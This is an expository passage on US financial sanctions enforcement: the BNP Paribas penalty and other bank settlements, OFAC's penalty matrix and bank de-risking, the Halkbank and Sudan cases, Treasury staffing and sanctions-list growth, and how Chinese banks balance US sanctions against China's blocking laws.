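BNP therefore gave up the full value of the payments, though most of that money belonged to its customers. If the bank had earned 1 percent on the payments, or $88 million, the penalty would have been about 100 times its earnings. The Sudanese figure includes only payments made after the bank had acknowledged in writing that the sanctions applied. Prosecutors also held the bank's poor cooperation against it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*.

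Several agencies shared the money. The Federal Reserve (2014) imposed a $508 million penalty, its largest up to then. JTA's *BNP-Paribas pays record $8.9b fine for sanctions busting* (2014) reported that the total included a $963 million settlement with the Treasury, which also covered Burma. New York's Department of Financial Services, the state bank regulator, received $2.24 billion. Export Law Blog criticized the regulator for citing $160 billion in dollar transactions for Iranian customers as part of its justification. The $160 billion is more than 200 times the Iranian total in the plea, and the U-turn licence may have allowed many of the payments before November 2008.

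The state regulator licensed BNP's New York branch, so it could also threaten to revoke that licence, which OFAC could not do. Its head, Benjamin Lawsky, proposed suspending dollar clearing as one condition for letting the bank keep the licence, according to Firstpost. A Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News (2014) described losing the licence as close to a death sentence for the bank. Thirteen people had to leave the bank, including its group chief operating officer.

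The suspension ran through 2015 and applied only to the business lines where the misconduct had occurred, such as oil and gas finance in Geneva, Paris and Singapore. BNP said it would clear those payments through another bank, so its customers could still pay in dollars, but BNP had to rely on a competitor that might take those customers. For two years BNP also could not clear dollars in New York or London for banks outside its group. The authorities had six months before the suspension began to make sure that payments would not stop.

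### The other settlements

BNP's penalty was several times larger than any comparable settlement. The Justice Department, the Manhattan district attorney, the Federal Reserve and OFAC took part in every case below.

| Year | Bank | Total | Other authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | HSBC (UK) | $1.92 billion | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, FinCEN |
| 2012 | Standard Chartered (UK) | $667 million | New York's Department of Financial Services |
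| 2014 | BNP Paribas (France) | $8.97 billion | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| 2015 | Commerzbank (Germany) | $1.45 billion | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| 2018 | Société Générale (France) | $1.34 billion | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| 2019 | Standard Chartered (UK) | $1.1 billion | New York's Department of Financial Services, UK Financial Conduct Authority |
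| 2019 | UniCredit (Italy) | $1.3 billion | New York's Department of Financial Services |

The totals for HSBC and Commerzbank include penalties for weak controls against money laundering as well as for sanctions violations. HSBC's weak controls had let Mexican drug cartels move money through the bank.

### OFAC's penalty matrix

OFAC calculates its own share with a published matrix, based on whether the bank reported the violations voluntarily and whether the case was "egregious". A case's egregiousness depends mainly on how deliberate or reckless the bank was, what its managers knew and how much it harmed the aims of the sanctions.

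The legal maximum for each violation of IEEPA is now $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount was last adjusted for inflation in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies would normally have raised it again in 2026, but a government shutdown left them without the price data they needed (Baker McKenzie).

For 1,000 illegal transfers of $1 million each, the matrix gives these starting points:

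| | Ordinary case | Egregious case |
|---|---|---|
| Bank reported voluntarily | Half of each transfer, up to $188,850: **$188.85 million** | Half the legal maximum: **$1 billion** |
| Bank did not report | Scheduled amount, up to $377,700 per transfer: **$377.7 million** | Legal maximum: **$2 billion** |

In ordinary cases, the penalty for each transfer rises with its size but stops rising once the transfer reaches $200,000, so the number of transfers can matter more than their total value. If the bank had sent the same $1 billion in 100 transfers of $10 million, the penalty for unreported violations would fall to $37.8 million in an ordinary case but remain $2 billion in an egregious one.

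OFAC then raises or lowers the starting amount. A bank that did not report but cooperates substantially can usually expect a reduction of 25 to 40 percent. In the egregious case, a 40 percent reduction would bring $2 billion down to $1.2 billion, still more than the starting amount for a bank that had reported. But a bank generally gets credit for a report only if it reaches OFAC before the government learns of the violation. If an American bank blocks a payment and reports it, as it must, the foreign bank usually gets no credit for later reporting the same payment.

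The matrix applies only to OFAC's civil penalties. Prosecutors can also seek forfeiture and criminal fines, so the matrix would be a poor guide to what BNP had to pay.

### Why a bank drops the customer

Suppose a trading company in Dubai sends 20 transfers a year of $1 million each, and its bank earns $50,000 a year from the account. The bank suspects that the company may secretly work for Iran. If it does, and the authorities find out, the matrix gives a penalty of about $7.6 million for an unreported ordinary case and $40 million for an unreported egregious one. The last row adds the $200 million in profits that the bank might lose if it could no longer clear dollars.

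| What the bank stands to lose | Risk at which the account stops being worth keeping |
|---|---|
| $7.6 million | 1 in 151 |
| $40 million | 1 in 800 |
| $240 million | 1 in 4,800 |

In the first row, a bank with 151 such customers, 150 of them lawful, would do no worse by dropping them all. These figures assume that the authorities catch every violation. If they caught one in ten, the bank could tolerate ten times the risk, but it would still drop a customer with a 1 in 480 chance of bringing down its dollar business.

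The bank could investigate instead, but that costs money too. Examining a company's owners, contracts and shipping papers takes about as much work for a small customer as for a large one. A charity that sends $500,000 a year might earn the bank $1,250 at the same rate, less than the cost of a thorough check. A compliance officer also gains little personally from keeping the charity and could lose their job over a bad customer.

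Fines are only one cause of de-risking. Banks also drop customers because of money laundering rules, low profits or fear of bad publicity, and they seldom explain which reason mattered most.

### Effective enforcers, at a price

There is good evidence that the threat changed banks' behavior. By the time the British and German banks refused BNP's customer in 2011 and 2012, American authorities had penalized several European banks, including Lloyds, Credit Suisse and Barclays. Mallard and Hanson's interviews also link the spread of automated screening to American penalties. The United States could not have hired enough officials to check these customers itself, and the banks pay for the checks.

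But the fines came slowly. BNP continued its Iranian business despite those earlier cases, and Standard Chartered made some of the payments in its second case after settling the first. Billion-dollar sanctions settlements with European banks seem to have stopped after 2019. This may be because banks complied better, prosecutors' priorities changed, or banks left the countries concerned.

When a correspondent bank leaves a country, it stops handling lawful payments as well as illegal ones. Matvos and Neiman found that unsanctioned banks in heavily sanctioned countries also lost correspondents. In *Broken Relationships*, Borchert, De Haas, Kirschenmann and colleagues found that exporters in emerging Europe sold less abroad when their banks lost correspondents as enforcement against financial crime grew stricter. Switching to another bank made up for only part of the loss.

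Aid groups have similar trouble. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, an association of nonprofits, about two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported problems with banks, such as delayed transfers and higher fees. The association campaigns for better access to banking, but its finding fits the arithmetic above. Sanctions usually exempt food, medicine and aid, but small, complicated payments can still be unprofitable for banks.

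Families who depend on money from abroad can lose their way of receiving it. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which had handled most transfers from the United States to Somalia, closed the accounts of the companies that sent them. Its regulator had criticized its controls against money laundering, so sanctions were not the only reason. Customers who lose a bank may turn to couriers and informal money changers, and investigators can then no longer see the payments.

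Banks may also refuse business that their own governments allow. According to BNP Paribas' *Sudan Litigation* (2025), Swiss and European sanctions on Sudan covered arms but left trade in cotton, oil and grain lawful. The bank has an interest in stressing this, but the 2014 penalty made European banks apply a stricter American policy to that trade whenever it was in dollars.

### Halkbank pays nothing

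The deterrent weakens if a bank's government can bargain over the penalty. In 2019, US prosecutors indicted Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, over what Law360's *Key Witness In Halkbank Exec's Sanctions Trial Avoids Prison* describes as an alleged $20 billion scheme to evade sanctions on Iran. The bank claimed immunity as part of a foreign state, but in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the main federal law on such immunity did not protect it from prosecution.

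Halkbank still avoided a trial by signing a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charges if the bank meets certain conditions. One condition was a report on its compliance, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Halkbank says case in US to end fully after court approval*. The court approved the dismissal on June 17, 2026. The bank announced that the case had ended without any penalty, according to Haberler's *ABD'deki Halkbank ceza davası kesin ve nihai olarak kapandı* (2026).

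BNP paid $8.97 billion in a case that involved less money than Halkbank's, but BNP had admitted its violations, while no court ever decided whether Halkbank was guilty. Türkiye's president had also raised the Halkbank case with successive American presidents. Other state-owned banks may conclude that their governments could get them similar terms, but they would be unwise to rely on that. OFAC designated another Turkish bank, Golden Global, over Iranian oil money less than three months after the Halkbank case was dismissed.

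### Sudanese victims sue BNP Paribas

BNP may have to pay more than its $8.97 billion penalty from 2014. In October 2025 a New York jury found the bank liable for helping Sudan's government commit human rights abuses. It awarded three refugees between $6.7 million and $7.3 million each, a total of $20.75 million, as Fortune (2025) reported. Their trial was a test for thousands of other claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Asks Appeals Court to Toss Sudan Abuse Verdict* (2026). At the average award, about 1,300 successful claims would cost as much as the 2014 penalty. BNP points out that the verdict covers only these three people and that the judge intends to try other claims individually.

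The court applied Swiss law because BNP's Geneva business had carried out the transactions. The judge told jurors that they could hold the bank liable if it "knew or should have known" that its services were contributing to the abuses. The harm also had to be reasonably foreseeable. The Swiss government objected that its law requires conscious cooperation and a specific link between the bank's conduct and each person's injury, but the judge rejected that reading.

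BNP appealed, and in May 2026 the Swiss and American governments filed briefs supporting its legal arguments, although the United States had earlier fined the bank for serving Sudan. The Sudanese victims suing the bank replied in August, with support from rights groups including ECCHR (2026). The appeals court had apparently not ruled by early December.

American banking associations argue in a brief, SIFMA's *Kashef v. BNP Paribas* (2026), that such broad liability would drive banks out of riskier countries and lead foreign banks to avoid dollar accounts. The associations represent companies that might have to pay, but their warning about dollar accounts is supported by what happened after 2014, when lending to Russia shifted from dollars to euros.

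## The Treasury offices that run financial sanctions

Banks do most of the checking and pay for it themselves, so the US government can run financial sanctions with a small staff. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the Treasury's Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence (TFI) had the equivalent of 708 full-time employees and spent about $246 million, according to the Treasury's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. Adani Enterprises paid more than that to settle its case over Iranian gas.

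### Who does what

The Treasury created the Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence (TFI) in 2004 to put its sanctions, intelligence and money laundering work under one official. Stuart Levey, who later announced the end of the U-turn licence, was the first to hold the job.

| Office | Main work |
|---|---|
| OFAC | Lists sanctions targets, grants licences, fines violators |
| FinCEN | Collects banks' reports of suspicious payments, applies Section 311 |
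| Office of Intelligence and Analysis | Supplies intelligence on targets and their finances |
| Office of Terrorist Financing and Financial Crimes | Develops policy and works with foreign governments, including at FATF |

FinCEN reports to the same under secretary but has its own budget, so its staff are not among the 708 employees. The offices often work on the same target, as FinCEN and OFAC did with the Emirati branches of United Bank Limited in December 2026.

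The intelligence office published 1,842 raw reports and finished analyses in 2025, up from 638 in 2021, though these counts do not show how many helped anyone choose a target.

### One designation, from file to removal

Suppose OFAC's investigators suspect that a trading company in Dubai sells oil for a listed Iranian firm. To sanction the company, they first need an executive order whose criteria it would meet. Many orders cover anyone who gives material support to a listed person, as this company would. The investigators then collect bank reports, company records, shipping data and intelligence, and write a memorandum explaining how the evidence meets the criteria.

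Treasury lawyers check whether the evidence supports each claim, since the company may later sue. OFAC needs only a reasonable basis for believing that the company meets the criteria, not the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a prosecutor would need.

Other departments then get a chance to object. For example, an order on human rights abuses requires the Treasury to consult the secretary of state and the attorney general, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The State Department might want to wait until a negotiation is over, and the Justice Department might be planning to arrest the company's owner. GAO's *Economic Sanctions* (2020) counted 13 agencies that help carry out sanctions.

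If nobody blocks the plan, OFAC publishes the company's name with its aliases, addresses and registration numbers. American banks must freeze its assets at once and report them to OFAC. The Treasury counted 99 percent of its 2025 listings as on time and free of errors. But an audit by the department's inspector general, *TFI's Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions Program Complied With Requirements*, found that records of designation decisions were not consistently complete or closed on time. The government relies on those records if the company goes to court.

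An American who still wants to deal with the company needs a licence. An application for a specific licence, which covers one applicant's transaction, may have to go through OFAC's managers, other agencies and other parts of the Treasury. OFAC now shows applicants which of ten stages their case has reached, but this does not speed up the decision. In September 2024 the law firm Yazdanyar complained that long waits were keeping many Iranian Americans from selling property in Iran, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Iranian Americans Facing OFAC Licensing Delays for Iran Property Sales* (2024). The firm has clients who want faster answers, but if a buyer gives up waiting, the delay has stopped the sale just as a refusal would have.

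Banks and companies also need to know what a new sanction means. They sent OFAC's compliance hotline a record of about 57,000 inquiries in 2023, or roughly 230 every working day, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Sanctions Office Announces Modernization Measures to Aid Compliance*. The Treasury aims to publish formal regulations within four months of a new executive order or mandate from Congress, but it never met that deadline in 2022 or 2023, and met it in 75 percent of cases in 2024 and 2025.

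If the Dubai company wants to get off the list, it has to petition OFAC. Since June 29, 2026, listed companies have been able to file petitions through an online portal, where they can also ask for some of the information behind the listing, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*.

### Companies that are not on the list

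US sanctions cover many more companies than those on the list. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company counts as blocked if listed persons together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly.

| Who owns the company | Does it count as blocked? |
|---|---|
| One listed person owns 49% | No |
| Two listed persons own 25% each | Yes, because their shares add up to 50% |
| A listed person owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the company | Yes, because the holding company itself counts as blocked |
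| A listed person owns 25% of each of two holding companies, which own 50% each | No, because neither holding company counts as blocked |

In both of the last two cases, a listed person might be entitled to a quarter of the company's profits through holding companies, but the rule blocks the company in only one.

The rule saves OFAC a lot of work because one listing can cover hundreds of subsidiaries, including any the owner sets up later. But OFAC does not publish a complete list of these companies, so JPMorgan has to find out who owns its customers and the companies they pay. It can buy ownership data from commercial providers, though many countries' company registers do not show the real owner. A bank that misses a hidden owner may be liable even if it did not know.

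A fixed threshold also invites evasion. A listed owner with 50 percent can sell 1 percent to a cousin and keep running the company. OFAC warns banks to be careful with such companies, and a bank that accepts a sham sale may still face penalties. Carey, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) found in *The State of OFAC Sanctions Enforcement in 2025-26* that, across its 2025 cases, OFAC expected companies to look past legal formalities to the economic reality of their relationships.

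The rule can also create more work for OFAC. When the United States sanctioned the Russian oil company Lukoil in October 2025, the sanctions also covered Lukoil's foreign arm, which Lukoil needed permission to sell. OFAC issued a general licence for negotiating a sale and kept extending it. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that one extension ran from May 30 to June 27, 2026. Short extensions keep pressure on Lukoil, but they force a possible buyer to plan a very large purchase one month at a time.

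### Enforcement in the European Union

The EU freezes the assets of companies that listed persons own or control. If a listed person can appoint most of a company's directors, the freeze may apply even if that person owns only 49 percent. This makes it harder to escape the freeze by selling a few shares, but it requires banks to judge who controls the company.

EU governments agree on the sanctions list together, but each country grants its own licences, investigates violations and punishes them. In Germany, the central bank licenses payments and a separate federal office licenses goods. A company that works in several countries may therefore get different answers to the same question. No EU office can fine a company for breaking sanctions the way OFAC can.

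A 2024 EU directive made national penalties more alike by requiring every member state except Denmark, which has an opt-out from such laws, to treat serious violations as crimes. For the most serious ones, the maximum fine for a company must be at least 5 percent of its worldwide turnover or €40 million. But national prosecutors still have to bring the cases, and a large German bank probably worries more about an American penalty like Commerzbank's in 2015.

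EU listings lapse unless member governments renew them, which guards against outdated entries. Asset freezes over Ukraine, for example, need renewal every six months. American listings lack this safeguard and normally stay in force until OFAC removes them.

### A list of nearly 20,000 entries

In July 2026, 23 years after Saddam Hussein's government fell, OFAC removed 33 Iraq-related entities from its sanctions list that it had added in 1991 or 1992 (Shalal 2026, *US Treasury trims 84 people, firms from its sanctions list*).

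The main list had fewer than 1,000 entries in 2000 and has nearly 20,000 today, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. Shalal gives a lower figure of more than 17,000, perhaps because of recent removals or a different way of counting. OFAC added 880 names in 2017 and over 3,000 in 2024, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries*. Much of the growth comes from Russia-related powers, under which the State Department and the Treasury had designated over 6,000 people and entities by January 2025.

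TFI's staff and budget have grown more slowly than the list:

| Fiscal year | Full-time equivalent staff | Budget, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 559 | 183 |
| 2022 | 594 | 204 |
| 2023 | 590 | 239 |
| 2024 | 690 | 243 |
| 2025 | 708 | 246 |
| 2026 (enacted) | 709 | 254 |
| 2027 (requested) | 715 | 269 |

These figures cover all of TFI and exclude emergency money for Ukraine, which also paid for some sanctions work. GAO reported that OFAC alone had 261 authorized positions in 2019. Between 6 and 26 percent of OFAC's positions had been vacant in the preceding years, even though its budget rose 58 percent from 2014 to 2019. OFAC blamed slow security clearances and competition from other agencies and private companies. OFAC's own rules add to this competition by creating well-paid jobs at banks, which need people who understand sanctions.

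With this staff, OFAC brought 17 enforcement actions in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to Sidley. That is very few for a system that covers thousands of banks, but OFAC can still deter them because a single case can be so expensive.

OFAC's computer systems are also a weak point. Treasury OIG's *OFAC's Licensing Program Would Benefit From System Enhancements* (2018) concluded that the office's case management system supported licensing well enough. In its 2027 budget request, the Treasury told Congress that the same system could no longer keep pace and that maintaining old technology took up most of OFAC's computing budget. The Treasury may have overstated the problem because it was asking for money, but OFAC did begin building a replacement in April 2025. The work will take about three years.

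Old entries take banks longer to check when they contain little more than a name. Suppose 10,000 people share a listed man's name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years. A bank that knows only the name might have to investigate any of them. If it also knows his year of birth, about 200 remain, and with the full date it would expect fewer than one innocent match.

In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent began a review of the sanctions list to remove outdated entries or add missing details. OFAC removed 76 entries that month and 84 in July, many of them for people who had died or companies that no longer existed. It also merged 18 sets of duplicates. A fourth round on December 7 removed 63 more, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Removes 63 Names From Sanctions List in Fourth Modernization Round* (2026).

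The Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Fourth Round of Sanctions Modernization Actions* reports more than 1,100 listings "removed or updated", while Newsroom America's account gives the same number for removals alone since the start of the administration. Either way, the number includes names removed because the government ended whole sanctions programs, such as the one on Syria. The first, second and fourth rounds of the review removed only 223 names, or about 1 percent of the list. Even 1,100 removals in nearly two years would be little more than a third of what OFAC added in 2024.

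### Results, departures and priorities

The Treasury under Bessent now argues that it should judge sanctions by their effect, not by the number of names listed, but it has had little basis for doing so. GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025) found that the responsible agencies had not set clear objectives with measurable targets for their Russia measures, so they could not fully assess their progress. GAO's auditors reviewed nearly 300 press releases, among other documents, to work out what the agencies were trying to achieve. The Treasury agreed to set targets.

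TFI's performance measures mostly count activity, such as outreach events, reports and error-free listings. These are easier to measure than whether a listing reduced Iran's oil revenue. But TFI cannot tell from these counts whether adding another thousand names would justify the extra work for banks.

In 2025 staff losses became a political issue. *Dropping the Baton* (2025), a report by minority staff of the Senate Banking and Foreign Relations Committees, reported that TFI could not replace departing employees fast enough, partly because of a hiring freeze that was supposed to exempt national security staff. Losses were especially heavy on teams working on Russia and Europe. At the State Department, all but two employees of the Office of Sanctions Coordination had been forced out.

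Democratic staff wrote this account to criticize a Republican administration, and budget figures show that TFI's staff grew from 690 in 2024 to 708 in 2025. But these are yearly averages, which can hide departures late in the year, and a stable total can hide the loss of experts on Russian banking. The State Department's losses also matter to the Treasury, which relies on diplomats to persuade other governments to cooperate.

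The same Senate staff found that in the first six months of Trump's second term, the Treasury, State and Commerce departments announced no new Russia measures of the kind the staff counted. The departments had announced at least 16 sets in every earlier six-month period since the 2022 invasion. The administration had chosen to negotiate with Moscow, though it later sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies. A lack of personnel does not explain the pause, because the administration announced 21 sets of Iran sanctions while it lasted. Paul Weiss's review of the year noted that the Treasury also turned its attention to drug cartels and to scam centers in Southeast Asia.

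In February 2026 John Hurley, the head of TFI, was preparing to leave after less than a year. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Sanctions Chief Poised to Leave After Bessent Tension* (2026) attributed this to disputes with Bessent over sanctions tactics and targets. According to a Washington Post report summarized in *US AML/CFT Chief Resigns* (2026), Hurley had objected to government surveillance of payments by Somali residents of Minnesota. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and neither cites a lack of money or staff.

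## Why Chinese state banks comply with US sanctions, and where they stop

China's largest state banks have mostly complied with US sanctions, even when the target was a Chinese official. Yet Beijing regards these sanctions as illegal unless the UN has authorized them, and it has far more to bargain with than Türkiye, which was able to bargain with Washington over Halkbank. China's banks are also much larger than Türkiye's. The Chinese state controls the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), the world's largest bank by assets, and several others nearly as big.

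### The Hong Kong Autonomy Act

In June 2020 China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. Congress responded with the Hong Kong Autonomy Act, which President Trump signed in July. Section 5(a) requires the State Department to report to Congress on people who have materially contributed to China's failure to keep its promises of autonomy for the city. The Treasury must then, under section 5(b), name any foreign bank that knowingly conducted a significant transaction with someone in that report, between 30 and 60 days after the report is submitted.

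Once the Treasury names a bank, the president must impose at least five of ten penalties within a year and all ten within two years, unless he waives them on national security grounds.

| Area | Penalties |
|---|---|
| Payments | No transfers through American financial institutions; no currency deals under US jurisdiction |
| Funding | No loans from American financial institutions; no American investment in the bank's shares or debt |
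| US government business | No role as a primary dealer in government debt; no holding of government funds |
| Property and goods | No dealings in property under US jurisdiction; limits on exports to the bank |
| People | No entry to the United States for the bank's officers; sanctions on its top executives |

The ban on transfers alone would end a bank's dollar clearing in New York.

On October 14, 2020, the State Department named ten people, including Carrie Lam, Hong Kong's chief executive. The US Treasury then searched classified and unclassified information for significant payments that banks had made for them after that date. On December 11 it reported that it had identified no bank, which Steptoe described as a relief for foreign banks. According to findknowdo's *Treasury Updates Report to Congress on Hong Kong Autonomy Act*, the State Department later added 24 people, and the Treasury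 still named no bank. The US Treasury (2021, 2022) reported that it had found no information on significant transactions with anyone listed. It does not appear to have named a bank since.

Banks may have refused to serve the listed people. But the Treasury also had a reason not to investigate too closely, because naming a large Chinese bank would have committed the president to penalties he might not want to impose.

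### Carrie Lam's cash

Lam's case supports the first explanation. OFAC had designated her and ten other officials in August 2020, two months before the State Department's report. Hong Kong's banking regulator told banks that the American sanctions had no legal force in the city. But people who spoke to Bloomberg at the time said that some of China's largest state-owned banks, including Bank of China, had begun taking steps to comply, such as refusing to open new accounts for the designated officials.

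In a television interview that November, Lam said she had no bank account. The government was paying her salary of about HK$5.2 million a year (roughly US$670,000) in cash, and she kept piles of it at home.

Carrie Lam could not use a bank in Hong Kong while she led its government, although the Chinese state controlled some of the city's biggest banks. It is unclear from her remarks whether every bank refused her or she avoided asking. Refusing her would have been an easy decision for the banks, because a personal account earns a bank very little and Beijing did not publicly order any bank to serve her.

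### Large banks and small ones

Trade with Iran is worth much more to China than Lam's account, and Chinese banks have found ways to handle it without exposing ICBC to sanctions. Bank of Kunlun, which the state oil company China National Petroleum Corporation controls, became a main channel for Iranian oil payments. After the Treasury cut it off from dollars in 2012, Kunlun could keep handling these payments in other currencies with much less to lose, because it had already lost its American correspondents.

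Il Giornale's *La banca cinese e i soldi di Russia e Iran* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that former American officials think Beijing deliberately leaves dealings with Iran and Russia to smaller banks so that any penalties fall on minor institutions. That is plausible, but much the same division would arise without a plan, because banks with little dollar business can charge for taking a risk that ICBC has good reason to avoid.

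Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank fits this pattern less well. It is a mostly privately owned regional bank from Yiwu, a wholesale center for small goods. Its assets of 396 billion yuan at the end of 2025 were less than a hundredth of ICBC's. Yet it handled more than $130 billion of international settlements that year and had a dollar account at Bank of America, so losing access to dollars would have hurt it badly.

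In October 2026 The New York Times reported that Russian buyers had used Chouzhou Bank's account at Bank of America to pay for restricted goods. *一条代理行链条上的稠州银行* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site FintecDaily, explains the route. Chouzhou pooled many customers' money in the account, so Bank of America dealt with Chouzhou and did not know its customers. In January 2025 a Russian company bought $73,000 of components for electronic warfare systems from a Hong Kong distributor. A bank in Abu Dhabi sent the money to Chouzhou's account, and Bank of America would have seen a transfer order but no description of the goods. In the first four months of 2025, more than 50 companies used the account to sell restricted goods to Russia.

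Chouzhou says the report differs significantly from the facts and that the bank has hired lawyers. FintecDaily found that, as of November 13, the bank was not on OFAC's main sanctions list or its list of banks barred from holding accounts at American banks.

Officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations had flagged the bank. Il Giornale reports that they held back partly because they could not easily establish whether the bank knew where the money came from. They also feared damaging relations with Beijing or destabilizing China's financial system.

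Large Chinese banks are not uniformly cautious either. *ICBC serves firms linked to oligarchs, autocrats to push China's agenda* (Alecci, 2026), published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), used confidential records to show that ICBC's London units had courted high-risk clients. A second ICIJ article, *ICBC helped Huawei spirit $1B out of London days after US indictment* (Alecci, 2026), reported that ICBC bypassed internal checks to help Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, move $1 billion out of London days after the United States announced the company's indictment.

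An indictment does not freeze a company's money, so the Huawei transfer was not in itself a sanctions violation. ICBC seems to avoid what American sanctions clearly forbid while helping favored Chinese companies where the rules leave room. Edgard Kagan, a former American ambassador, describes similar behavior in China's dealings with Iran. He says in ABC News' *Trump's new economic squeeze on Iran has a big challenge* (2026) that the Chinese have been careful not to cross explicit red lines but "haven't addressed the spirit" of American demands.

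### The December 2023 order

On December 22, 2023, President Biden signed an order that tightened US sanctions rules for banks dealing with Russia. It let the Treasury freeze a foreign bank's American assets or restrict its American accounts if the bank handled significant transactions for Russia's military-industrial base. The rule applied to payments in any currency, so a bank in Shanghai could lose its account in New York for handling such a transfer from Moscow in yuan.

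The order also did not require proof that the bank knew what it was paying for, which weakens one of the reasons officials gave for sparing Chouzhou, at least for its Russian business. OFAC does, however, consider managers' knowledge when it decides whether a transaction is significant. In June 2024 OFAC widened the definition of the military-industrial base to cover everyone blocked under its main Russia program, including the banks Sberbank and VTB.

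Chouzhou reportedly told Russian customers in February 2024 that it would stop handling their payments. If the later allegations are right, either it resumed or its customers found a way around the restriction. Other Chinese banks delayed or returned payments that spring. According to Chinese customs figures, exports to Russia grew 47 percent in 2023 but were about 16 percent lower in March 2024 than a year earlier. They still grew about 4 percent over 2024 as a whole. Weaker demand for Chinese cars may explain part of the slowdown, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the order.

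The trouble continued in June 2026, when Alexander Vedyakhin, the first deputy head of Sberbank, complained of "constantly occurring gaps" in payments with China, Ma reported. Payments had to pass through more intermediary banks, which often rejected them without a detailed explanation. The yuan had helped Russia avoid dollars, but a payment in yuan still needs a Chinese bank willing to handle it. By November the yuan's share of payments for Russian exports had fallen to 22 percent and the ruble dominated Russia's trade with Asia, according to bankingnews.gr's *Αμερικανικό μπλόκο στο γιουάν* (2026). The Greek news site blames Chinese banks' fear of American secondary sanctions.

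Some of the money has moved out of the banks. Rowley and Baghdasaryan (2026), in *Sanctions-evading China-bound billions turn untraceable in Moscow*, describe one such trade at Sadovod, a 160-acre market in southeast Moscow. Those payments will leave little trace in American or Chinese bank records.

### Chinese laws against compliance

China has laws that punish companies for obeying foreign sanctions. The two most important for banks date from 2021. Under the Blocking Rules, the Ministry of Commerce can forbid anyone in China from following a foreign law that unjustifiably restricts Chinese trade with a third country. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets the government retaliate against discriminatory foreign measures. It also lets a Chinese company sue anyone who harms it by carrying out such measures.

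The ministry issued no order under the Blocking Rules for more than five years, while Beijing criticized American sanctions in public and quietly let its largest companies comply, according to Fortune's *China’s unprecedented defiance of U.S. sanctions triggers showdown* (2026). That changed after OFAC designated five private Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil. The fifth, Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian, was much more important than the small facilities OFAC had usually targeted.

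| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| April 24 | OFAC designates Hengli's Dalian refinery |
| April 28 | OFAC warns that foreign banks dealing with the five refineries risk sanctions |
| Before May 1 | China's financial regulator tells the largest banks to pause new yuan loans to the refineries |
| May 2 | The Ministry of Commerce forbids anyone in China to comply with the sanctions on them |

The pause in lending is good evidence that American pressure extends beyond dollar clearing, because the loans were in yuan, from Chinese banks to Chinese companies, and needed no American bank. Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026) reported that the regulator asked banks to review their dealings with the refineries and make no new loans while they waited for further guidance. The Edge Singapore added that banks were not to call in existing loans. The instruction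 was verbal, and the reports rest on unnamed sources. Reuters could not immediately confirm them, according to investingLive (2026).

The regulator gave this guidance before the blocking order, so it was not telling banks to break the order, but the two policies still conflicted. Steptoe (2026) thinks the regulator probably wanted to limit escalation and protect the banks from American penalties.

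The May order binds Chinese people and companies, the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, and foreigners in China, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). A bank that disobeys may face a warning, an order to correct its conduct, or a fine of no set amount. Eurasia Group analysts quoted by The Wealth Advisor (2026) say the refineries can also seek compensation in Chinese courts from banks that stop serving them. Trivium China (2026) considers the refineries' Chinese banks the most exposed, because following the order risks American secondary sanctions.

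Hengli's parent company expected to arrange 235 billion yuan ($34.4 billion) of bank credit in 2026, so its lenders had to take the conflict seriously, but they have some options. A bank can make payments in yuan, which are harder for American officials to see, or ask the ministry for an exemption on grounds of exceptional hardship. It can also refuse a loan by citing credit risk rather than sanctions. A court would have difficulty establishing the real reason, since a company under American sanctions is a riskier borrower.

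The first bank lawsuits under these laws in 2026 concern American banks, which face a sharper conflict because American law binds them directly. Haiyue Energy, a Chinese state-controlled company, wired about $40 million to an oil trader in Hong Kong in July 2023, but two American correspondent banks never completed the transfers. Seven months later, OFAC designated the trader as a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In May 2024, the banks told Haiyue that they had frozen the money or released it to OFAC.

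Haiyue, which is not itself sanctioned, sued the two banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai in February and March 2026. Both courts accepted the cases, which were still pending when Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) described them. If Haiyue wins, the banks may have to pay in China for complying with OFAC in the United States.

The legal pressure is likely to grow. In April the Chinese government created a "Malicious Entity List" for foreigners who promote foreign measures it considers improper. Ma (2026) reports in *China vows new legal shield that could counter US sanctions* that in June Vice-Premier He Lifeng promised further legal protection for finance. After visiting Beijing in May, Trump said he was considering lifting the sanctions on the five refineries. The blocking order may have influenced him, but the two governments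 were also negotiating over trade.

### Whether the largest banks are too big to cut off

When Treasury Secretary Bessent launched his campaign against Iran's financial ties in August 2026, he said no one was beyond the reach of American sanctions. He would not confirm whether Chinese banks were targets, according to webindia123's *No one is above the reach of US sanctions* (2026). Ведомости's *Китайский МИД высказался против американских санкций в отношении банков* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry rejected such sanctions in advance as unlawful and unilateral.

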